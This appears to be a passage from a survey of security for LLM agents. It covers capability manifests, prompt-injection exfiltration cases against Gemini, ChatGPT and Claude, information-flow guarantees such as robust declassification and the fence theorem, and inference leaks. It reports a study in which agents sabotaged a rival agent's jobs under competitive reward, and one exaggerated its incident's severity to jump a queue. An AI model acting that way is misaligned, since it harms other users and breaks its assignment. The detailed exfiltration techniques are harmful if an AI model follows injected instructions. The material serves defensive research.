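Jiang and colleagues found that manifests mattered more than anything else in deployment. In this part of the evaluation, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. It blocked 90.9 per cent of attacks when the manifests were written from a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3 per cent of attacks and completed half of the legitimate tasks.

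Even the 90.9 per cent may give too favourable an impression, as Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, shows. An attacker needs only one mislabelled source. If a catalogue of tools depends on *M* independent labelling decisions, each wrong with probability *p*, the chance that it contains at least one open path is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴹ*.

If *p* is 8 per cent and three in ten tools read confidential data, a catalogue of 10 tools has three such sources and is open with probability 1 − 0.92³, or about 22 per cent. A catalogue of 200 tools has 60 such sources and is open with probability 99 per cent. The system blocks 92 per cent of attacks in both cases, so the block rate does not reflect this difference. Simulations with ChainCaps matched the formula, and the open version of APPA made the same decision on all 488,400 paths tested.

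Real labelling errors are less independent than this. When 15 language models wrote labels for the same tools, a model that labelled one source too generously tended to do the same with others. At the same error rate, this clustering would leave a 200-tool catalogue open about 35 per cent of the time. An error in such a catalogue would usually expose many sources at once.

Karunanithi also had the models label 114 real tools from GitHub, Sentry and two other services. Their labels blocked 89 per cent of attacks, but nine of the 15 catalogues still had an open path. Giving the models the organisation's written policy reduced the number of open catalogues to six. The three strongest models then made only one such error in 279 decisions, which left one catalogue open even though 92 of 93 attacks failed. An attacker would still have to find the open path to cause a breach.

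DelegateGuard has the same weakness. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient external address to the root grants, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as designed. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes credentials whose lifetime and call limit can only fall as agents pass them on. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded against the system on two benchmarks, but Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it cannot make up for an overly broad policy or a wrongly trusted source. The vendor can reduce the danger by keeping unlabelled data inside the company and by testing every confidential source against every kind of outgoing channel. Testing only web requests would miss a source that the manifest wrongly allows into email.

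### Permission that is broader than the assignment

A correct credential can still allow more than the current task requires. The vendor's engineer is allowed to work on both companies' tickets, so an agent with her permissions can change a Birch ticket when she asked only about Alder. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) calls the set of permitted actions *P* and the set of assigned actions *D*, where *D* ⊆ *P*. It defines a violation as any action in *P* ∖ *D* (permitted but not assigned) that changes something. The study involves no prompt injection or stolen credentials.

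In the main experiment, two copies of the same model each prepare a software release on a shared system before a deadline. Each has a written assignment for its own release, but its role also permits it to cancel the other's jobs. Under the competitive reward, an agent that scores *S* while the other scores *S*′ receives

50 + (*S* − *S*′)/2.

An agent that is losing by 0 to 100 receives nothing. If it sabotages the other release, both score 0 and it receives 50.

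Kanchi varied whether the reward was competitive or independent, whether the list of suggested actions included interference with the other agent's jobs, and whether the list stated the consequence. Permissions and tools stayed the same. The table shows how many of 52 runs included a violation when the list included interference.

| Reward | Consequence | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
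|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the list left out interference, no run included a violation, even though the agents still had the tool for it. Controlling the list is therefore useful, but it is not a safeguard to rely on, because in an earlier, smaller test with a queue of security incidents, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs without any such suggestion.

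Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs. Their stated reasons were mostly about harm and fairness, and only about 28 per cent mentioned whose work it was. The models might therefore act outside an assignment when doing so looks harmless, which the study did not test.

Kanchi argues that organisations cannot match permissions to tasks because assignments change hourly and access policies change slowly. Derived credentials weaken that argument, since Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took only about five microseconds to issue a narrower token. But the broker still needs information about what the task covers. Kanchi's defences depend on the same information, in the form of a record of which agent is responsible for which resource.

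Kanchi tested those defences on a revised incident queue, where each agent had to resolve one incident and both could meet their deadlines. One defence was a program that blocked any action on a resource assigned to someone else. The other was a model that judged each call against the assignments. Without either defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. DeepSeek V3.2 interfered in 24 of 40, and the other agent missed its deadline in 14. Both defences stopped all the interference, and agents missed at most one deadline in 40 runs.

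That one missed deadline had a different cause. An agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take the other's place in the queue, which served the most severe incidents first. Both defences allowed this because the incident belonged to the agent and setting its severity was part of its assigned work.

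## Untrusted text that steers a permitted release

An assistant can send its user's data to a stranger even when it uses only that user's permissions. The security company Miggo published details of such a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant on 19 January 2026, by which time the attack no longer worked. SiliconANGLE covered the flaw the same day in *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

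According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. Nothing happened until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether she had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read her calendar, came across the instructions and followed them. It created a new event, wrote a summary of her private meetings into the description, and gave her a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

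The user was entitled to read every meeting in her calendar, so limiting Gemini to reading what she could read would have blocked nothing. She was also entitled to create events. The data leaked because the new event described meetings the attacker couldn't read, and the attacker could read that event.

### A ceiling on items and recipients

The restrict-only property, as defined for the support assistant, limits what the user herself receives. A host can extend it to everyone else by listing pairs instead of items. Let *C*⁺(*s*) be the set of pairs (*i*, *r*) for which the trusted rules let recipient *r* have item *i*. Let *D*⁺(*s*, *x*) be the pairs that the application releases when it handles the untrusted text *x*. The extended property is that, for every *s* and *x*,

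*D*⁺(*s*, *x*) ⊆ *C*⁺(*s*).

The user's original ceiling is the set of items that *C*⁺(*s*) pairs with her.

To enforce this, the host has to know who can read whatever a tool writes, and the tool's arguments may not show it. A calendar event need not name everyone who can open it. The host therefore looks up Aud(*d*), the set of people who can read destination *d*. It allows a write that draws on a set of items *I* only if

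*I* × Aud(*d*) ⊆ *C*⁺(*s*),

where × forms every pair of an item and a reader. Suppose the user has three meetings on Tuesday, and both she and the attacker can open the new event. The write would release six pairs. The three that include the attacker are outside the ceiling, so the host blocks the write. The same rule would have stopped the Supabase demonstration, in which a coding assistant copied private data into a ticket that its author could read.

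*APPA* tracks such pairs by labelling each value with the people who may read it and combining labels by intersection, as ChainCaps does with its budgets. The check also has to account for what a tool is about to read. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. The agent may have read nothing confidential before that call, so a check of its current label alone would allow it. APPA therefore combines the current label with the label the tool's result will carry before checking the recipient.

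Pairs do not help when the attacker is a permitted recipient. Suppose Alder's rules let the assistant send invoices to two accounting firms, because the old firm is finishing last year's audit. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to send March's explanation to the new firm, but a planted instruction in a file from the old firm leads the assistant to send it to the old firm too. Both pairs are in the ceiling, so the restrict-only property holds, but the old firm caused a release that nobody at Alder wanted.

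### Robust declassification

Declassification is a deliberate release of protected information to someone who could not otherwise see it. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition for systems that do this while attackers can affect some of their inputs. The declassification is robust if an attacker cannot influence whether a release happens or what it contains. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with one line of code:

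```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here *z* is secret and anyone can read *y*. An attacker who can set *x* decides whether the program releases *z*, and one who can copy a different secret into *z* decides what it releases. The line is robust only against attackers who can't do either. In the calendar flaw, the invitation's text determined both whether data was released and which data.

To state this precisely, let view(σ, *a*) be what the attacker sees when the system's secrets are σ and the attacker supplies the text *a*. Declassification is robust if, for any secrets σ₁ and σ₂ and any texts *a* and *a*′,

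view(σ₁, *a*) = view(σ₂, *a*) implies view(σ₁, *a*′) = view(σ₂, *a*′).

If a harmless message does not help the attacker tell two secrets apart, no malicious message will either. A reviewer can therefore check what the system releases when nobody attacks it, without imagining every attack.

Robustness and the restrict-only property are independent. The restrict-only property allows untrusted text to influence a release as long as the release stays inside the ceiling, so the old accounting firm's instruction did not violate it. A program that emailed Alder's invoices to Birch every night regardless of what anyone wrote would be robust, but it would exceed any sensible ceiling.

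Many useful systems, however, are supposed to respond to outsiders. If a supplier asks when Alder will pay a bill and the assistant replies with the date, the supplier's message has caused the release. Myers and colleagues accept that robustness is too strict for such cases and add an operation called endorsement, which explicitly treats a particular untrusted value as trusted. The resulting guarantee, qualified robustness, allows attackers some influence where values are endorsed.

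If a system runs code that a model writes, and that code can endorse values, one endorsement might lead to others that no programmer intended. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) prevents this by rejecting generated code that contains an endorsement and by forbidding a second endorsement of the same value.

### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

CaMeL, a design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from adding a release to a task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program containing the tool calls the task needs. The other reads documents and emails but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every call.

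For the Gemini user's question, the program would read the calendar and print an answer, and text in an invitation could not add a step that creates an event. The bookkeeper's program would contain one email to the accountant. A planted instruction could not add another email, but it could distort the explanation. If the program gets the accountant's address by having the second model search old correspondence, planted text could also change the address, and the policy would then have to block the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's checks can block, but somebody has to write the policy that specifies who may receive the data. Checks on each value can also miss information that an observer infers from the steps a program takes.

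CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. The sending agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the outsider. Every agent followed its program correctly. The researchers prove that this weakness is almost unavoidable when such agents pass each other ordinary messages and any of their tools returns untrusted data.

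The proposed remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent writes its program without seeing the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL system, and in none with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. All of these agents ran without data policies, so the results measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, not how well it controls who receives data.

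### FIDES, APPA and approval for one call

FIDES, also from 2025, labels each message and tool result by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and a fixed policy checks the labels at each tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes FIDES's rule for actions, which allows a call only if the decision to make it is based on trusted input. Once the model has read a customer's ticket, this rule can block an email the user wants, because the ticket might have prompted the model to send it. FIDES can avoid some of these refusals by hiding untrusted values from the planning model and having a separate model answer questions about them.

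*APPA* also uses labels but adds ways to continue after a refusal. One is for an outside authority to approve an exact call. If the assistant is not allowed to email the accountant, the authority can approve a specific message to that address. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the organisation sets limits in advance on what it may approve. The approval works once and leaves the labels unchanged, so a second email needs a second approval. A model under an attacker's control can ask for a release but cannot approve it or alter the call afterwards. If the authority is a model, it may still approve the wrong call within its limits.

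*Agent libOS* has a similar one-time release, tied to the agent, the destination, the content, and the versions of the sources and policy. It does not require a trusted plan and does not claim to stop untrusted text from redirecting the agent. It also does not control what recipients do with the data.

APPA can also have a temporary copy of the agent read an untrusted ticket and return only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. Instructions in the ticket then cannot reach the main agent. A hostile ticket can still make the copy return a false severity, so an organisation that trusts the returned values gives the ticket some influence.

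The APPA researchers compared their system with two configurations of FIDES that they built from Microsoft's documentation. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the ranges cover all three. The "hostile prompts" encouraged the models to follow instructions they found in data.

| Test | Measure | APPA | FIDES, labels and checks only | FIDES, with hidden values |
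|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, ordinary prompts | Tasks completed | 64.2–75.8% | 55.8–72.5% | 26.7–65.8% |
| | Successful attacks | 0% | 0–0.8% | 0–3.3% |
| AgentThreatBench, hostile prompts | Tasks completed | 69.2–76.7% | 60.8–74.2% | 24.2–74.2% |
| | Successful attacks | 0% | 25.0–30.8% | 5.0–25.0% |
| Bench-Corp, both kinds of prompt | Tasks completed | 87–91% | 36–45% | 36–46% |
| | Successful attacks | 0% | 26–35% | 27–35% |

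The comparison is weaker evidence about FIDES than it appears. Bench-Corp, which the researchers wrote themselves, tests rules about exact recipients, the order of steps and outside approval, and the FIDES policies did not include those rules. With ordinary prompts and DeepSeek, the simpler FIDES configuration completed more of AgentThreatBench than APPA did because it left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked. With hostile prompts, the same gap let through 103 of 150 attacks on the memory.

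Much of APPA's usefulness comes from its ways of recovering from refusals. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88 per cent of Bench-Corp. That fell to 56.5 per cent without the temporary copies and to 35 per cent when refusals came without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case.

### Typed releases

The same text can be a reasonable source for one part of a tool call and a dangerous one for another. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a log from an automated software build. An agent can use the log to identify the file that failed, but it should not use the log to determine whether somebody has approved a change to that file.

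A typed release lets a value from untrusted text fill one field of one tool call. Trusted code converts the value to a standard form, checks it against trusted data, and issues it for that field only. In the support assistant, an old email could supply the accountant's address if that address is on a list Alder has verified. The release would not let the email determine the attachment or cause a second message.

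Two further checks apply before the call runs. If the call contains something the receiving system will interpret, such as SQL or a change to a program, trusted code must authorise its exact effect. The call also needs permission to run, which stops untrusted text from causing repeats or retries. All three authorisations refer to the same record of the proposed action, so any change to that record invalidates them.

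In 400 runs with coding agents, no action reached its destination with an unauthorised field, effect or call. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 runs the host could not parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed effect had no authorisation, and in 35 the action ran but did not accomplish the task. The models often proposed actions that the gate had to stop. In one test, open models chose an unauthorised field in 196 of 300 cases. In a separate set of 192 cases, checking only that calls had the right format let every unauthorised action through.

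Most of the work is writing the policy. For 24 kinds of destination, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields and write 141 tests for the code that checks values. An audit of the first version found 18 problems, nine of them high-severity, including approvals in ordinary language and releases not tied to a particular field. Someone writing policies for another organisation would probably make similar mistakes.

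A typed release is a form of endorsement, so untrusted text can still influence it. If both of Alder's accounting firms are on the verified list, text from the old firm could steer the choice to that firm's address. To prevent that, the host would have to take the recipient from the bookkeeper's request.

### An agent that never obeys untrusted text

Robust declassification rejects useful agents unless someone marks exceptions, and a ceiling on pairs requires someone to list what each recipient may receive. Dongol instead derives the standard from the task. The method applies to agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted, as CaMeL does, and pass every tool call and untrusted read through a monitor. It compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

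The comparison concerns what an attacker can distinguish. With a given text, the attacker can tell two secrets apart if two runs that differ only in the secret look different from outside. Let *L*(*a*) be the pairs of secrets that the real agent lets the attacker tell apart with text *a*, and *R*(*b*) the pairs that the reference agent lets the attacker tell apart with text *b*. The real agent is relatively secure if

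⋃ *L*(*a*) ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*b*),

with the unions taken over all texts. Robust declassification requires *L*(*a*) to be the same for every *a*. Relative security lets it vary, provided that every distinction the attacker obtains is also available from the reference agent, possibly with a different text.

In Dongol's first example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email tells the agent to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the agent obeys. The reference agent would ignore that email but would send the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. The attacker has learned only what such a request would have revealed, so the agent is relatively secure against this injection.

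The second example gives the agent access to a private password-reset code. The attacker's email contains an instruction to include the code, and the agent does. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails.

| Criterion | Sending the calendar | Sending the reset code |
|---|---|---|
| No influence of secrets on what the attacker sees (noninterference) | Rejects | Rejects |
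| Robust declassification | Rejects, unless the plan endorses its test for a meeting request | Rejects |
| A ceiling that lets anyone have the calendar | Accepts | Rejects |
| Relative security | Accepts | Rejects |

The ceiling and relative security give the same result here, but someone has to write the ceiling, while relative security takes its standard from the plan. If a vendor can show that the reference agent never discloses more than the calendar, a theorem extends that limit to any relatively secure agent running the same plan. If Gemini's plan consisted of reading the calendar and answering the question, the calendar flaw would count as a leak, because the reference agent would never create an event.

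The definition can accept an agent that discloses more than the plan would. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a four-digit code and replies only "right" or "wrong". For any two codes, some guess tells them apart, so the definition is still met when an injection makes the agent send the whole code. An honest guesser would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing the code. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this agent because it requires the reference agent's text to be chosen from the attacker's text alone, without knowledge of the secret.

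### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection can call. The theorem doesn't depend on which texts the model mistakes for instructions. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, has verified the proof.

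The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model has read no hostile instruction, so the two runs are identical. After it, the monitor denies every injected call, and the denial changes nothing the attacker can see. The reference agent waits during each denied call. All other steps come from the shared plan, and the monitor answers them the same way for both agents. The attacker therefore sees the same messages in both runs.

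The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each injected instruction produces one tool call and nothing else.
- The model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing, and the theorem does not count a difference in the number of messages as a leak.
- Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker cannot see denials.
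- The run ends. For an assistant that runs indefinitely, the model must not go on obeying injections for ever.

Dongol shows how a secret can leak without the first assumption. Suppose the plan reads an email and sends a copy back to its author. An injected program could replace the stored email with a secret without making any tool calls. The plan would then send the secret itself, using a tool that the fence had to leave available. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes prevents this, as long as the fence also blocks their calls and reads.

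An assistant that handles one request after another needs the monitor to restore the tools it has blocked. The monitor can do this safely only in a new session, when the model's context no longer contains untrusted text. Otherwise, instructions in an old email could make the model misuse a restored tool. Long-term memory can carry untrusted text into a new session. In an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a web page made the assistant save an instruction in its memory. Later conversations loaded the memory, and ChatGPT sent the user's messages to the attacker in the address of an image. The monitor can prevent this by treating memory as untrusted and restricting the agent's tools when the agent loads it.

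The fence also has to come early enough. Dongol compares plans in which the agent itself asks the monitor to lock its sending tool:

| Order of steps | What an injected instruction could send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Data already in memory, such as notes from an earlier session |
| Lock, read the email | Nothing |

The lock on the tool has to take effect by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Locking the tool just before the agent reads the secret can be too late, because an injection includes its own instruction to send data. The model may follow that instruction at any time after it reads the email, and the agent's memory may already contain something private.

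For the calendar flaw, this means Gemini would lose the ability to create events as soon as it read a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations. It could still answer the user's question about Tuesday, but a request to find a free hour and book a meeting would fail because Gemini would have to read the calendar before booking.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

An agent that has read untrusted text can send something with the user's approval. In Dongol's example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets a reply that Alice has approved, and sends that reply. The agent also holds private data, but its plan never includes sending it.

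Suppose Alice's approval unlocks the sending tool for one call with any content. An instruction in the email can make the model call the tool after she approves her reply but before the plan sends it. The monitor allows the call, and the private data goes to the attacker. The injected call also uses up the approval, so Alice's reply never goes out.

When the approval covers only the exact reply, the monitor compares each call with the approved text. If the private data differs from that text, the monitor denies the injected call. If they are identical, it allows the injected call and denies the planned one. Either way, the attacker receives one message containing the reply Alice approved. Dongol proves that this is relatively secure against every injection that tries to use the sending tool, provided the attacker cannot observe timing and the model does not obey injected instructions forever.

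An attacker who can observe timing learns slightly more. When the private data equals the reply, the injected call sends the message one step earlier than planned, so the attacker knows that the two are the same. The reference agent always sends the reply at its planned step, so its timing never reveals this.

*APPA*'s approvals are exact, while Progent's are broader because they cover whole rules. If the bookkeeper approves the rule "send email to our accountant", planted text can still determine what the email contains. Approving the finished message and its address prevents planted text from changing either, although the text may already have influenced the draft she is reading.

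### What relative security ignores

A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can do nothing either. Dongol's model of CaMeL-style labels shows how this can happen. The agent has a separate model write a reply from the user's private notes and an outsider's email. The reply counts as private because the notes went into it, so the monitor blocks it, even when the reply is honest and contains nothing from the notes. The agent is secure against every injection but cannot do its job, so a developer has to test separately whether it completes its tasks.

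The criterion also does not cover harm that reveals no secret. An injection that deletes Alder's invoices would pass if the attacker learned nothing from it. Even the accepted calendar example breaks Alice's instructions, since she authorised replies to meeting requests and the attacker didn't send one. Relative security does not test whether the plan is correct, either. If the planning model misinterprets the bookkeeper's request and includes Birch's invoices in the email, the reference agent sends them too.

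Dongol excludes several common kinds of agent, including those that choose each tool call as they go, which have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Dongol also excludes systems with several agents, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

Removing a tool can make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose a plan deliberately sends a report to an outsider, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same report by fetching a web address that contains it. While the sending tool works, the reference agent also discloses the report, so the injection causes no additional disclosure. If the vendor removes the sending tool but leaves web access, the reference agent discloses nothing, and the injected fetch counts as a leak. A gate that enforces a ceiling on pairs makes the same decision about the fetch with or without the sending tool,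 because it checks the report and its reader against the trusted rules.

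## Leaks that remain when each decision is within its limits

A gate that checks every item and its reader against the trusted rules can still let protected information out, because a permitted answer may depend on data the gate withheld. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning treat this as a separate problem from access control. They call the safeguards against it inference controls, which are meant to stop users from deducing confidential values by combining statistics. *Secure Databases* (1979) explains that access control alone cannot solve the problem because it keeps no history of the information it has already given out.

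### Totals that reveal one salary

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total salary in a department, but should keep each person's record private. One safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. The system should also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone, because subtracting such a group's total from the total for the whole database gives the total for the few people left out. In a database of *n* records, the system therefore answers only if the group has between *k* and *n* − *k* members, where *k* is the smallest group size allowed.

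In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that this safeguard almost always fails. Their example is a table of 12 university employees with *k* = 2, so the system answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Somebody knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to find out her salary. The system refuses to give a total for female computer science professors because she is the only one, but it does answer questions about two larger groups:

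| Group | Members | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

Dodd earns $15,000. The description "women who are not computer science professors" is a tracker, meaning that it can be used in a permitted question to help answer a forbidden one.

That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for everybody in the database. Any group *T* with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. If *q*(*G*) is the total for group *G*, and *C* is a group too small to ask about, then

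*q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone) = *q*(*C*).

Everyone belongs to either *T* or its complement, so adding the two totals counts the members of *C* twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for *C*. In the example, the seven men are a general tracker. The total is $119,000 for Dodd and the men, $90,000 for Dodd and the women, and $194,000 for everyone, which again gives $15,000 for Dodd.

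Finding a general tracker is usually easy. Denning and colleagues cite a result that, if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible groups can be used as general trackers. Raising *k* above a quarter of the database rules out general trackers, but other trackers usually still work, and with *k* that high the database answers too few questions to be useful.

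The same thing could happen in the support assistant without violating the restrict-only property. Suppose the vendor lets customers compare their spending with totals for groups of at least five companies, which puts those totals within the bookkeeper's access ceiling. If she asks for the March total for all customers in her city, and then for all except freight companies, the difference may be exactly what Birch paid. The property doesn't prevent this because both answers are within her ceiling, and it limits only the items she receives, not what she can calculate from them.

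### Filters on a field the user cannot read

Answers other than totals can also reveal hidden values. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools. The data owner sets the maximum access, each agent's policy can only narrow it, and the proxy removes or masks protected fields before the agent sees a result. They tested it with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work, and with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted a run as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The proxy reduced the failure rate from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent.

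In one run, the proxy masked a column of email addresses, but the agent could still use that column in a search filter. The agent searched for addresses containing particular text and reported that two rows matched "@partner" and one each matched "yara" and "singh". The failure count did not include this leak because no address had appeared anywhere. Of the two models that judged the answers, one classified this as disclosing a protected fact, and the other as revealing only that protected data existed.

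A user can recover the entire value of a hidden field by filtering on it repeatedly. If the field has *N* possible values and each filter rules out half of those remaining, this takes about log₂ *N* filters. A discount stored as a whole number from 0 to 63 per cent takes six, starting with "discount is at least 32".

To prevent this, the answer must not change when only the hidden value changes. Let *R*(φ, *v*) be the number of rows the user gets when her filter is φ and the hidden field of one record contains *v*. The requirement is that, for every φ and any two values *v* and *v*′,

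*R*(φ, *v*) = *R*(φ, *v*′).

Suppose φ tests the hidden field, and the record matches if the field contains *v* but not if it contains *v*′. The two counts then differ by one, which breaks the requirement. So a user must not be able to filter by a field she may not read. Sorting or grouping by the field would also break the requirement, because both change how the rows are arranged.

The rule applies only to conditions that the user controls. Millstone and colleagues point out that a ban on all filters over hidden fields would also disable legitimate row-level policies. For example, the tenant condition must read the tenant field even if the bookkeeper cannot see it. She cannot vary that condition, so she cannot use it to test guesses. The host should therefore check each field name in her filter against the fields she may read, and add the policy's own conditions separately.

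In SQL, the inner query that restricts the rows to Alder's can also restrict the columns. If it passes on only the columns the bookkeeper may read, an outer condition on any other column causes an error. If it passes on masked addresses, her filter tests the masked text. But she can then no longer find a ticket by its sender's address, even when she already knows that address.

This rule does not help when someone can work out the hidden value from the visible data. In 4 of 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had combined a person's visible name with the usual format of the company's addresses, sometimes while explaining why it would not disclose the address. The proxy had worked correctly, but anyone with the same two facts could have made the same guess. The company would have to hide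 one of those facts or accept that the address is not secret.

### Choosing among permitted links

An agent can pass on information through its choices even if it can't write anything of its own. If an observer sees which of *n* permitted options the agent selects, each selection conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, so *m* selections convey at most *m* log₂ *n* bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

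Suppose the support assistant sorts tickets into 16 categories, and customers can see the category of each ticket they file. The category of each ticket can convey 4 bits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so an attacker who files four tickets could receive the whole code if the model follows the instructions in them. All four tickets would pass a check that their categories are valid.

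The security company Radware showed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT's research agent add private data to the end of a web address, which let the website's owner read the data in the request. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from altering links. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, got around that restriction with an attack called ZombieAgent. The attacker's email supplied finished links, with separate ones for each letter, digit and space, and instructed ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the private data. ChatGPT opened every link as written. With 37 characters to choose from, each request could reveal up to 5.2 bits.

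Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The details appeared in Radware's *ZombieAgent* on 8 January 2026.

A similar attack worked on Claude later that year. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's web-fetching tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a previously fetched page had linked to. Ayush Paul built a website that asked Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of requests revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which also removed an ordinary way of browsing.

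OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a less restrictive rule. ChatGPT can open a link automatically if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI decided against allowing only a short list of trusted sites, partly because this would cause frequent warnings, which teach people to click without reading, and partly because a trusted site may redirect the agent to a hostile one.

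An address that the crawler found independently is much less likely to contain the user's private data, but the choice between two such addresses can still depend on that data. The rule alone would not stop an attacker who published a page for each letter and waited for the crawler to find them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved. A choice can reveal private data unless something prevents the data from influencing it, such as having the agent choose the link before it reads anything private.

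### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant answers "You may not open Birch's merger agreement", the bookkeeper learns that the agreement exists. The host should give the same response, in about the same time, whether a document is missing or forbidden, because timing can reveal a secret, as it did with approved calls.

A model with a veto can leak what it is supposed to protect. Suppose a judge model blocks any answer that would reveal the discount Alder is negotiating. A receptionist asks whether it is 10 per cent, then whether it is 15 per cent, and gets the answer "no" both times. When she asks about 20 per cent, the judge blocks the answer, so she learns that the discount is 20 per cent. To prevent this, the judge has to block the answer to every question about the size of the discount, including answers that are harmless.

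Millstone and colleagues' proxy gives the agent the same error for every denial, without naming the policy or the reason. They acknowledge that when the proxy removes records from a result, an agent that isn't told may treat the rest as complete, but a warning could reveal that protected records exist.

An explanation can also help an attacker plan the next attempt. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to adjust her rent payment to match a notice from her landlord. The notice raises the rent, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. A guard blocks the payment and can then respond in several ways:

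- It can say only that the request failed. The attacker learns little, but the agent gives up and the rent stays at the old amount.
- It can explain that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The attacker then forges a second record.
- It can state that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient, and give the details of the previous payment. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker gets no condition to fake.

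FORK trains a guard to write the third kind of message. A model playing the attacker reads every message and adapts to it, and another model revises the guard's written instructions after each round. The table shows results for an agent running on Qwen3-Next-80B, a 2025 model, against attackers who could read the messages.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
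| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained, explanations | 31.1% | 68.4% |

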